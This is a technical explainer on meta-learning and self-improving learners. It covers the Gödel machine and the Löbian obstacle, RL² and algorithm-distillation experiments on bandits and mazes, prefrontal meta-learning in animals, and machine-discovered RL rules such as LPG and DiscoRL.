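Schmidhuber's main theorem gives a reason why a machine that accepts the first improvement it finds should not get stuck with a mediocre one. The target theorem compares a rewrite with keeping the present code, which would go on searching. The utility of keeping the present code therefore already includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later.

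Suppose that a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns a reward of 1 per step. It has found a rewrite that would earn 2 per step, or 2,000 in total, but its present searcher would find one that earns 3 per step after another 100 steps. No further improvements are possible after either rewrite. Waiting would earn 100 + (900 × 3) = 2,800, so the target theorem is false and the machine should keep searching. If the better rewrite were 600 steps away, waiting would earn only 600 + (400 × 3) = 1,800, and the machine should switch at once.

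Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", and his proof consists of little more than this observation and the assumption that the axioms are consistent. The term means only that running this rewrite is better than waiting for this searcher to find another one. A different searcher might have found a much better rewrite much sooner, and the resulting program may be far from the best possible. Consistent axioms can also misdescribe the environment, in which case the machine can validly prove from them that a rewrite is an improvement and then make itself worse by running it.

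Since utility extends to the end of the machine's life, a proof that a rewrite is good also accounts for all the further rewrites it leads to. Schmidhuber says that all the meta-levels therefore collapse into one, which is his answer to the endless chain of learners that Vilalta and Drissi described. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a hundred years to live spends ten of them building faster hardware, after proving that this will raise its total reward.

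### Finding the proofs

Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives more time to shorter proof-building programs. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets about K⁻ˡ of the time. If some program can prove theorems of difficulty k within f(k) steps, the searcher needs at most a constant times f(k) steps. Computer scientists call this asymptotically optimal because the constant stays the same however hard the theorems are.

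But the constant can be enormous. In a language with ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets one part in 10³⁰ of the search's running time. If the program takes 1,000 steps by itself, the search could take about 10³³ steps. At a billion billion steps per second, that would take about 30 million years.

Schmidhuber replies that the Gödel machine, unlike earlier designs, can rewrite its searcher and so remove the constant. Some improvements should also be easy to prove, since the machine only has to show which option is better, not how much each is worth. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to make the change. But the original slow searcher still has to find the first proof. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, so engineers could start with a far better searcher than the 2003 one.

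To prove that a rewrite will increase future reward, the machine needs axioms about how the world will respond, and a better searcher would not supply them. The axioms can be very weak, such as that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, but then the machine may be able to prove the benefits of only a few useful rewrites. Stronger axioms would allow more proofs but would also be more likely to be false. An engineer who changes how a neural network learns rarely has axioms from which an improvement follows, so they test the change instead.

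Some improvements cannot be proved at all. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement for a similar class of self-modifying programs. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine would ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and argues that people could not do much in such cases either. That argument is the weakest part of his defence, since people often adopt useful changes based on experiments. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have also replaced proofs with statistical estimates.

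### Trusting a successor's proofs

Another problem appears when the new version will itself go on rewriting things on the basis of proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse it with a simplified agent. The agent has a default action, and it takes another action only if it finds a proof that the other one is at least as good. It is now considering a successor that works in the same way, and it would like to reason like this:

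1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor has proved is true.
3. Therefore the successor will never do worse than its default.

The agent cannot make step 2 of this argument if the successor uses the same axioms, because it would have to prove that whatever its own axioms prove is true. That includes the statement "if the axioms prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this statement amounts to the claim that the axioms are consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

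Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. If a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it can already prove φ. In the agent's case, φ is the statement that an action is at least as good as the default. The agent could therefore trust its successor's proofs about every action only if it could already prove that no action is worse than the default. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. It may prevent an agent from approving even an obviously safe rewrite.

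Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes things worse. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not mind when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button is pressed, so it can safely do nothing now. At the next step it reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to get around the obstacle, but it runs into almost the same paradox. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to formal logic.

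Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the obstacle in two ways. It cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent. It also cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it can prove anything, so its current code might happen to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy, and then adopt it. The machine therefore has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its current code.

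This obstacle does not block every rewrite. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine whose starting program has a long, unrewarded set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. No future version could earn more than the machine would by starting to press now, so the proof that switching is better needs no assumption about what later versions would prove. The obstacle matters when the value of a rewrite depends on how well the successor reasons, which is the typical case in recursive self-improvement.

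Researchers have suggested several ways around it:

- **Weaker and weaker axioms.** An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are slightly weaker than its own. If it starts seven levels above the standard axioms of set theory, it can justify seven rewrites in this way and then has to stop.
- **Trust in a limited class of statements.** Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of axiom systems, each of which can prove that the next one is right about statements such as "up to any time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent that uses them can justify rewrites indefinitely. The method also works for sums of discounted rewards, provided that the quantities involved are computable.
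- **Some code that stays fixed.** In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggests that the problem becomes manageable if the new agent may think but not act, which could mean restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. He also offers a solution without that restriction, based on a different notion of what it is to assert something.
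- **A different logic of belief.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to contradictions by way of Löb's theorem, and proposes two logics that avoid them.

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem. The simplest remedy is to keep the code fixed, but this gives up self-rewriting, the Gödel machine's most distinctive feature. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an AI Alignment Forum post about this line of research, preferred work on systems with a fixed meta level, as long as the AI underneath could still become very powerful.

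### Speed and compounding

None of these results implies that a learner will improve quickly or that its gains will grow. The Bayesian optimum is the best a learner can do on one family of tasks. A learner that reaches it still learns within each episode, but further episodes don't improve how it learns. The theory doesn't establish how long training takes to reach this optimum. The equivalence between memory and self-rewriting concerns what networks can represent, and it also holds for networks that rewrite themselves badly.

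The Gödel machine comes closer to improver gain, because a rewrite can produce a better searcher, which can find later rewrites sooner. But Schmidhuber's theorem requires only that each rewrite be better than waiting. A machine that never finds a proof satisfies the theorem, and so does one whose first rewrite doubles the speed of its searcher, whose second adds 1%, and which finds nothing after that. Schmidhuber also points out that if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the searcher. That rewrite would be globally optimal in his sense, but the machine could not rewrite itself again without a searcher.

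## Networks trained with reward in their input

The proofs set a limit on how well a learner that takes reward as input can do, but they don't show that ordinary training comes close to it. In 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. trained recurrent networks on large numbers of small tasks and compared them with the best human-designed algorithms for the same tasks.

### How the training works

In RL², the system built by Duan's team, a trial consists of one or more episodes in the same task:

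1. The computer draws a task at random from the family and resets the network's memory.
2. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if an episode has just ended.
3. The network updates its memory and chooses an action.
4. When an episode ends, the task returns to its starting state, but the network keeps its memory.
5. After the last episode, the computer draws a new task and resets the memory again.

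Because the memory carries over from one episode to the next, the network can use what it found out in the first episode when it starts the second. The outer loop maximises the discounted reward of the whole trial, so the network can get more reward overall by exploring in the first episode.

Duan's team trained a network with 256 recurrent units using trust region policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy. For its lever tasks, Wang's team trained an LSTM with 48 units using advantage actor-critic. In this algorithm, the network also predicts the reward still to come, and actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. The LSTM received its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull as input, and its memory was reset after every episode.

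Wang's team trained the network on 20,000 pairs of levers, with 100 pulls per pair. They then froze its weights by setting the outer algorithm's learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new pairs.

### Results against hand-designed algorithms

Duan's lever problems had 5, 10 or 50 levers, each giving a reward of 1 with its own hidden probability. The team compared RL² with established methods, including Thompson sampling, UCB1 and the Gittins index. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimated reward of levers it has rarely tried. The Gittins index gives each lever a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Always pulling the lever with the highest score is Bayes-optimal for an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 problems.

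| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The comparison's setup did not favour RL², because Duan's team told the Bayesian methods the true distribution of payouts and tuned the settings of the other competing methods separately for each case. RL² sometimes scored above the Gittins index, but this does not mean it exceeded the Bayesian limit, because the team had to approximate the index, the number of pulls was finite and rewards were not discounted.

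With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² achieved only about 88% of the Gittins index's gain over random choice. To find out why, the team trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it performed as well as the method itself. So the network could represent a better learner, but the outer loop had failed to find it. Ortega and colleagues called the assumption that training finds the best learner a network can represent very strong.

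The pattern was similar in tasks where actions also change the situation. Each task had ten states and five actions, and the rewards and the effects of actions were random. With 10 episodes to learn in, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best of six hand-designed methods. With 100 episodes it fell behind, at 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well in short trials because there is too little time to map the whole task, and the outer loop can learn directly how soon to stop exploring.

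Wang's team measured regret, the expected reward that a learner loses by not pulling the best lever every time. On pairs of independent levers, its network had less regret than Thompson sampling or UCB, but more than the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, which the team picked using separate test episodes, so they show what training can achieve rather than its typical result.

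Duan and colleagues also tested the agent in mazes, which it saw as images. It received a reward of 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.04 at every step. After training on 1,000 small mazes, the best run took an average of 52.4 steps to find the target in the first episode of a new maze and 39.1 in the second. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and started searching again, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights. This is weaker evidence of learning from reward than the lever results, because the agent could see the target and might have shortened its second route by remembering the images, even if the network ignored its reward input.

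### Using reward as information

One of Wang's tasks shows especially clearly that a network can treat reward as evidence. In each episode, the network had five pulls to spread across eleven levers. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the good lever changed from episode to episode. The eleventh lever gave at most 1 and usually less, but the amount identified the good lever. For example, a reward of 0.2 meant that lever 2 was the good one.

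The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first and then went straight to the good one, which earns 0.55 + (4 × 5) = 20.55 on average. A learner that ignores the eleventh lever and tries the others one by one until it finds the good one averages only 11. An algorithm that only repeated highly rewarded actions would have little use for a lever that gives a reward of 0.2, but the network used that reward to determine which lever to pull next.

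In another task, the payout probabilities changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. A good learner should give more weight to recent rewards when the probabilities are changing quickly. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the network's choices and found that the network's effective learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes. The network's only information about which kind of episode it was in came from its own rewards.

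A third task had two stages. Each first choice usually led to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and one place was much more rewarding. If an unusual transition led to a reward, a learner that just repeats rewarded actions would make the same first choice again, while one that takes the transitions into account would switch, because the other choice usually leads to the more rewarding place. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it just repeats rewarded actions. Psychologists usually take this pattern as a sign of planning, but Wang and colleagues suspect that their network found a shortcut, since a learner that represents the situation in the right way can make the same choices without looking ahead.

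### Failures on unfamiliar tasks

The learned procedures fit their training tasks, which helps on similar problems and can hurt on others. Wang's team trained networks on several families of lever pairs and tested each network on all of the families. In most families, the payout probabilities of the two levers summed to 1. Networks trained on these linked levers did better than the network trained on independent levers whenever the test levers were linked, and worse when the test levers were independent.

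The difficulty of the training tasks also affected how well networks generalised. A network trained on linked levers with reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 did about as well on a harder pair, 0.4 and 0.6, as a network trained on that pair. But networks trained only on the harder pair generalised poorly to the easier ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harder problem may have been too difficult for the network to learn properly.

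RL² degraded less abruptly in its mazes. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, it still found the target about 97% of the time. But its second route was at least as short as its first in only 71.4% of them, compared with 91.7% of the small mazes.

One remedy is to restrict what the network can memorise. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* describes SymLA, a learner made of many small recurrent units, which uses the same weights for every action. Suppose the left lever always gives the reward during training. An ordinary network learns to pull left and scores 10 out of 10, but it scores nothing if someone swaps the levers. SymLA has no weights specific to the left lever, so it can only do well by learning from the rewards. Its first pull is a guess, so it averages 9.5 both before and after the swap. In the paper's tests, SymLA generalised better than a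 plain recurrent network to unseen action and observation spaces, tasks and environments.

Another remedy is to train on so many tasks that memorising them stops working. Kirsch and his co-workers made many tasks from one set of handwritten digit images by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. Their transformers received correct labels instead of rewards, but the problem is the same. A transformer that has memorised its tasks does well on them from the first image and does not improve. One that recognises tasks improves as it sees more examples, but only on tasks from its training, while a general learner also improves on new tasks.

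Learning became general abruptly as the number of training tasks grew, and the resulting learners could even classify images of a different kind, such as clothing. The size of a network's memory predicted its success better than its number of weights did, which makes sense because a general learner has to keep everything it knows about a new task in its memory.

### Larger worlds and borrowed learning histories

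DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, applied the RL² recipe on a much larger scale. Its tasks took place in a simulated three-dimensional world, where a program could generate an enormous variety of landscapes, goals and hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. The agent's inputs included its last action and reward, and it used a transformer as its memory. During training, an automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. Given a few attempts at a new task, the agent improved about as fast as human players. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied tasks all helped. The test tasks were new but came from the same simulated world, and people had designed that world and the outer loop.

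Training by reward is slow when rewards are rare. Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced an alternative, algorithm distillation, in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its observations, actions and rewards throughout training. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because these histories span many episodes, the transformer has to reproduce the algorithm's improvement to predict its actions well. On new tasks, the transformer improved without any change to its weights.

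The transformer even needed less data than the algorithm it imitated. An imitator can learn faster than its source if, for example, its training records skip some episodes, because it then learns to make several steps of improvement at once. But unlike RL² training, imitation doesn't directly reward good exploration, and the imitator tends to inherit the weaknesses of its source.

The method also needs a lot of data. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that researchers may have to train thousands of ordinary learners to get enough records. It also notes that the ability to learn in context is unstable and can fade as training continues and the network comes to rely on what is stored in its weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of these records the critical design choice.

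The strongest successors from 2026 address different weaknesses. *Vintix II* (2026) concentrates on task variety. Its predecessor applied algorithm distillation to many kinds of task at once and did well on its training tasks, but its performance on unseen ones was limited. Vintix II instead learns to predict good actions directly. It trained on 209 tasks from 10 domains, with more than 700 million recorded steps, and its developers tested it on 46 others. They report substantially better performance on unseen tasks than earlier systems of this kind. Other researchers have given language models similar training. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), for example, a model trained on games such as Minesweeper and was tested on others, such as Mastermind.

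The computation a transformer needs rises steeply with the length of its history, so engineers usually cut off the oldest part. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that instead uses a second transformer to compress old experience into a fixed number of memory slots and keeps only recent steps in full.

It was tested on a lever task that was interrupted after 50 pulls by a stretch of meaningless steps and then continued for another 50 pulls. All the networks had trained with interruptions of 50 steps. A standard version with a short history forgot the first half of the task and had to explore again. A version with a long history coped with 50 meaningless steps but did much worse with 100 or 200, so it had learned a procedure that depended on the length of the interruptions in its training, an irrelevant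 detail. The compressed version did about as well at all three lengths as UCB, the algorithm whose records it had trained on.

The tasks called "unseen" in this research vary widely in how new they are. In one task that Ma and colleagues used, agents search a dark 9 × 9 room for a hidden goal. The goal has only 81 possible positions and the agents trained on nine tenths of them, so an unseen task is a new goal position in a familiar room.

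### Testing for posterior sampling

If a network learns as the theory predicts, it should treat evidence in a Bayesian way. Ma and colleagues derive a formula for what a perfect imitator does in algorithm distillation:

P(a | h) = Σ_M P(M | h) × P(a | h, M).

The imitator weights each possible task M by how well it fits the history h, and acts as the source algorithm would in each. But an ordinary learning algorithm chooses its actions from the history alone, so if the imitator sees the full history, the last factor is the same for every task and the formula reduces to copying the source. Inferring the task matters only when part of the history is missing.

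The theory is more informative about the decision-pretrained transformers (DPTs) of Jonathan Lee and colleagues, which perform posterior sampling under ideal conditions. Thompson sampling is the best-known form of posterior sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether this result holds for networks that can be trained in practice, using two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet in the paper's lever tasks.

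Under the first condition, the network's choices may depend only on the relevant totals. If a lever has paid three times in five pulls, the order of the wins and losses gives no further information about it. The team sorted each history by reward, from lowest to highest, and checked whether the network's choices changed. For levers with continuous payouts, they also replaced the individual rewards with others with the same total.

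The second condition, called the martingale property, is that a learner's choice probabilities must stay the same on average over the continuations it predicts. Take two levers with unknown, uniformly distributed payout probabilities. A Thompson sampler starts by choosing lever A with probability ½. If it pulls A and gets a reward, that probability rises to ⅔, and if it gets nothing, it falls to ⅓. Both results are equally likely in advance, so the average is still ½. In the test, networks generate possible continuations of a history, and the average choice probabilities afterwards are compared with those at the start. A standard DPT cannot do this because it predicts only actions, so two variants were built that also predict rewards.

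The DPT failed the first condition in all 56 tests. The largest p-value, the probability of a difference this large if the condition held, was about 0.0002. Both variants failed this condition too. One variant failed every test of the second condition, and the other failed all but two. The team then changed the network's design so that the order of the history could not affect it. The redesigned network still failed when they replaced the rewards, and the variant with this design still failed the second condition.

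These networks are therefore not exact posterior samplers, but the p-values don't measure how far off they are, because each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small deviations. In one family of lever tasks, a variant that failed both conditions still earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues conclude that good performance does not show that a network is a posterior sampler.

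The result is also consistent with the close match to Bayes-optimal behaviour that Mikulik and colleagues found in recurrent networks, because they measured how large the differences were, while Chen and colleagues asked whether there were any. The second condition would not apply to a Bayes-optimal learner, which picks the best action instead of choosing actions in proportion to its beliefs.

### Learning to learn in animals

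In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described a similar effect in monkeys. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After several trials, Harlow brought out a new pair. The monkeys learned slowly at first, but with later pairs they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95% of the time, according to *Structure learning in action*.

On the standard account, dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward and so adjusts connections in the brain. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2018) suggested that this slow process trains the prefrontal cortex to be a second, faster learner, which learns through changes in its activity. The paper's simulated networks reproduced Harlow's curve with their weights frozen, although the results were averaged over only the 14 of 50 networks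 that had reached top performance. Simulations like this show that the mechanism could work, but they don't show that brains use it.

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in mice that chose between two waterspouts whose reward probabilities kept changing. In five mice, the team used light to block a major form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. These mice improved more slowly over 30 sessions than five control mice. The same treatment had no detectable effect on mice that were already experts, but when the team silenced the region's activity in experts, they largely stopped using their reward history. These results fit the theory that slow changes in connections build a fast learner that then runs on neural activity. The team could not rule out a role for other kinds of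 synaptic change, and many other brain regions also take part.

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded prefrontal activity in four rats learning that food sites run out and recover. As the rats learned this rule, the activity began to reset on their way to a new site, before they found out whether it held a reward.

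### Is it only conditioning on history?

Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist who worked on both of Wang's papers at DeepMind, has said that the second learning algorithm emerged without anyone designing it. Critics find this unsurprising, because the best policy has to depend on past rewards when the payouts are hidden, and reinforcement learning is supposed to find good policies. They argue that the network is just a policy that conditions on its history, and that calling this a new learning algorithm is misleading.

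The critics are right that nobody should have been surprised. Duan's team set out to produce this effect, and Hochreiter and colleagues had already produced it with correct answers in place of rewards. But the argument doesn't show that the network isn't learning, because accepted learning algorithms also apply fixed rules to past data. UCB1 maps a history of pulls and payouts to the next pull, and gradient descent maps data to weights.

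A better version of the objection is that the network may only be recognising a task it already knows. When Wang's levers gave reward with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, there were two possible tasks, and the network only had to work out which one it was in. A simple rule, such as usually repeating whichever choice was recently rewarded, would do fairly well there. That rule would not explain the results on the eleven-lever task or the changing learning rate, but those networks were also identifying a few unknown facts about a familiar kind of problem. Kirsch's experiments suggest that the difference between recognising a task and learning one is real and can be tested, because only a general learner improves on tasks unlike those it trained on.

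A system with frozen weights can still get better at a task as it proceeds, whatever one calls that improvement. A test that looks only at the first few steps can therefore underestimate what the system will be able to do later.

The other question is whether such a network improves its own way of learning. Of these experiments, the task with changing payouts comes closest, because the network adjusted its learning rate during the episode. But the outer loop had trained it to do this. When the next episode began, the computer reset the network's memory, and the network started again with the same learning procedure.

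## Learning rules discovered by machine

RL² stores its learning procedure in the same weights as everything else the network has learned, so researchers can't extract it to train a different network. They can avoid this problem by making the learning rule a separate network. This network receives a record of an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, and its output determines how the agent's weights change. The agent doesn't have to receive its reward as input. Once the outer loop has trained the rule, anyone can use it to train new agents, as they would a hand-written algorithm.

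### The meta-gradient

To improve such a rule, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in the rule would affect the agents it trains. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation. The agent's weights θ change to

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η),

where τ is a stretch of experience, including its rewards, and η stands for the parameters of the rule. The agent then acts with its new weights, and this fresh experience yields a score J. By the chain rule of calculus,

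dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη).

Here dθ′/dη is the effect of the rule on the agent's new weights, and dJ/dθ′ is the effect of those weights on the score. Their product is the meta-gradient, and the outer loop moves η a small step in that direction.

Take the two levers from the start, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. Suppose an agent always pulls the left lever first. It has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and it pulls left again with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is ½ at the start. Its learning rule is

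w′ = w + η₁r + η₂(1 − r),

where r is the reward from the first pull. Both η₁ and η₂ start at 0, so at first the agent learns nothing.

If the first pull gives a reward, the agent should pull left again, so raising w′ increases the expected reward of the second pull, at a rate of ¼. Since r = 1, only η₁ affects w′, so the meta-gradient is +¼ for η₁ and 0 for η₂. If the first pull gives no reward, the agent should switch, and raising w′ lowers the expected reward at the same rate. Now only η₂ affects w′, and its meta-gradient is −¼. The outer loop therefore raises η₁ and lowers η₂, producing a rule that favours staying after a reward and switching after a failure.

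A rule without r as an input would change w by the same amount in both cases. The meta-gradients of +¼ and −¼ would cancel, so the rule would never improve. The argument that a learner needs its reward as an input therefore holds here too, but for the rule rather than the agent.

A real agent goes through many thousands of updates. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) points out that a change in η affects every update that follows. Following these effects through an agent's whole training takes too much memory, so researchers usually follow them through a short window of updates. This biases the outer loop, which may miss changes that help only much later.

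Xu and colleagues used the meta-gradient to tune two numbers in a hand-written algorithm while the agent was learning. One was the discount factor, and the other set how far the agent relied on its own predictions of future reward. This produced a record performance on 57 Atari video games. For the score J, they fixed both numbers at values they chose, so the agent could not raise J simply by changing how it counted its rewards.

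### From a learned objective to a whole rule

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, went further with a system called MetaGenRL. In most algorithms a person writes the objective function, the formula that training tries to minimise. In MetaGenRL it is a small LSTM, which goes through the agent's experience in reverse order, so that it has already received the later rewards when it reaches an action. At each step its inputs are the reward, the action taken, the action that the policy would take now, the time and two estimates of future reward. Its outputs add up to a single number L, and the policy's weights φ change to

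φ′ = φ − ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to φ. A critic, a separate network that predicts future reward, then estimates how good the new policy is. The outer loop differentiates this estimate back through the change in φ to improve the objective, so it doesn't have to train an agent from start to finish to find out whether the objective was any good.

MetaGenRL learned an objective on a simulated lunar lander and a running robot called Cheetah, then used it to train new agents on a hopping robot. These agents reached an average return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO, a widely used hand-written algorithm, and 5 for RL², which was trained on the same two tasks. Transfer to the lander was much weaker. Agents trained there with an objective learned on Cheetah and the hopper averaged 18, compared with 187 for PPO. RL² also did better on Cheetah, one of its own training tasks,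 where it reached 5,180 against MetaGenRL's 2,185. Keeping the rule separate from the policy makes it harder for the outer loop to memorise its tasks, which helps on new tasks but can reduce performance on old ones.

Kirsch and colleagues did not try removing the reward input, because they expected that to be disastrous for transfer. When they removed the estimates of future reward, new agents made no meaningful progress. The objective therefore depended on a critic that learned by a method people had written.

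Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wanted the outer loop to find a replacement for such estimates too. In their system, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs its policy π and 30 further numbers, y, which have no assigned meaning. For each step, the rule receives the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It returns a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's weights change in proportion to

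π̂ ∇log π(a | s) − α ∇D(y, ŷ),

where D measures how much two distributions differ and α is a coefficient. The first term makes the action just taken more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second moves y towards its target. At the start y is useless, and it can affect the policy only if the rule learns to base π̂ on it.

After training, y contained nearly enough information to recover the standard estimates of future reward, though nobody had programmed the outer loop to treat such estimates as useful. It contained estimates for several discount factors at once. A variant that learned only π̂ and used a hand-written method for predicting reward did much worse.

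Because LPG receives neither the observation nor the identity of the action, it can train agents in any environment with a choice of actions. The team trained it on 15 small environments, mostly grid worlds and simple chains of choices with delayed rewards, then used it to train agents on Atari games. The agents beat human players on 14 games but fell well short of the best hand-written algorithms. However, the rule had not been trained on anything as complex as an Atari game, and its Atari performance improved as the team added toy environments to its training.

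### DiscoRL

Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this on a much larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their method is called DiscoRL, and the network that serves as the learning rule is called the meta-network. Each agent has five outputs:

- its policy π,
- a set of predictions y for the current situation, with no assigned meaning,
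- a set of predictions z for each possible action, also with no assigned meaning,
- q, an estimate of the future reward from each action, and
- p, an auxiliary prediction about the policy.

The meta-network receives a short stretch of these outputs, along with the rewards and the signals that mark the end of an episode. It emits targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent's weights change to reduce

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux,

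where L_aux is a further term that trains q and p. The DiscoRL team argues that targets can express more kinds of learning than a single learned number to minimise, as in MetaGenRL. For instance, a target for the present can depend on the agent's predictions about the future.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn nothing useful. Each agent in a large population plays its own game, and all of them use the same meta-network. The outer loop measures how well they do, computes a meta-gradient through a window of each agent's updates and adjusts the meta-network to suit the whole population. It replaces agents after 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for new agents as well as experienced ones.

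The team produced two rules. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives these details:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments used in discovery | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Computing | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | interquartile mean of 13.86 | similar |
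| Crafter | competitive | human level |
| Sokoban | lower than Disco103 | close to the best published result |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. On the usual Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score, so Disco57's score of 13.86 means it beat random play by almost 14 times as much as a human did. No published hand-written rule had done as well. Disco57 also needed less running time than MuZero, a strong hand-designed system that plans ahead.

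Disco57's results outside Atari are better evidence that the rule is generally good than its Atari result, because it was discovered on those Atari games and could be fitted to them. It beat published methods on ProcGen, which was not used to discover it. It also took third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without the specially designed rewards or subtasks that people often add. The agents in these tests had different observations and actions from those on Atari, and some had far more weights than the agents used in discovery.

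Disco103 did better than Disco57 on every reported benchmark except Atari. ProcGen and DMLab-30 were among its training environments, so only Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban test its transfer to new ones. The DiscoRL team concludes that rules improve as the training environments become more numerous, varied and complex. Comparing these two rules isn't enough to establish this, because Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computing, about 123,000 core-hours against 66,000. But the conclusion is consistent with the LPG team's results, which also improved when they added toy environments.

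The predictions y and z did more than estimate reward. They often spiked shortly before large rewards, and they contained information about how random the policy would soon become. When the researchers disturbed the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed a lot, so the rule was using these discovered predictions to train the agent.

People still designed much of this system. They chose the agents' architecture, the five kinds of output, the formula that compares outputs with targets, the outer optimiser and the window over which it works. They also chose the environments, which came with human-written rewards. The search could not find a rule that needed a sixth kind of output or that learned in some way other than moving outputs towards targets. The meta-network's weights did not change after discovery ended.

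### Memory inside the rule

Disco103 can still adapt during an agent's training, because it has a recurrent memory that carries over from one update to the next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what this memory does by wiping it after every update without changing the rule's weights. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant. The rule scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for constants from 0.001 to 1,000 with its memory intact, but only for constants from 1 to 1,000 when the memory was wiped. How Disco103 handles small rewards therefore partly depends on what it has picked up during that agent's training, so the rule itself learns while its weights stay fixed.

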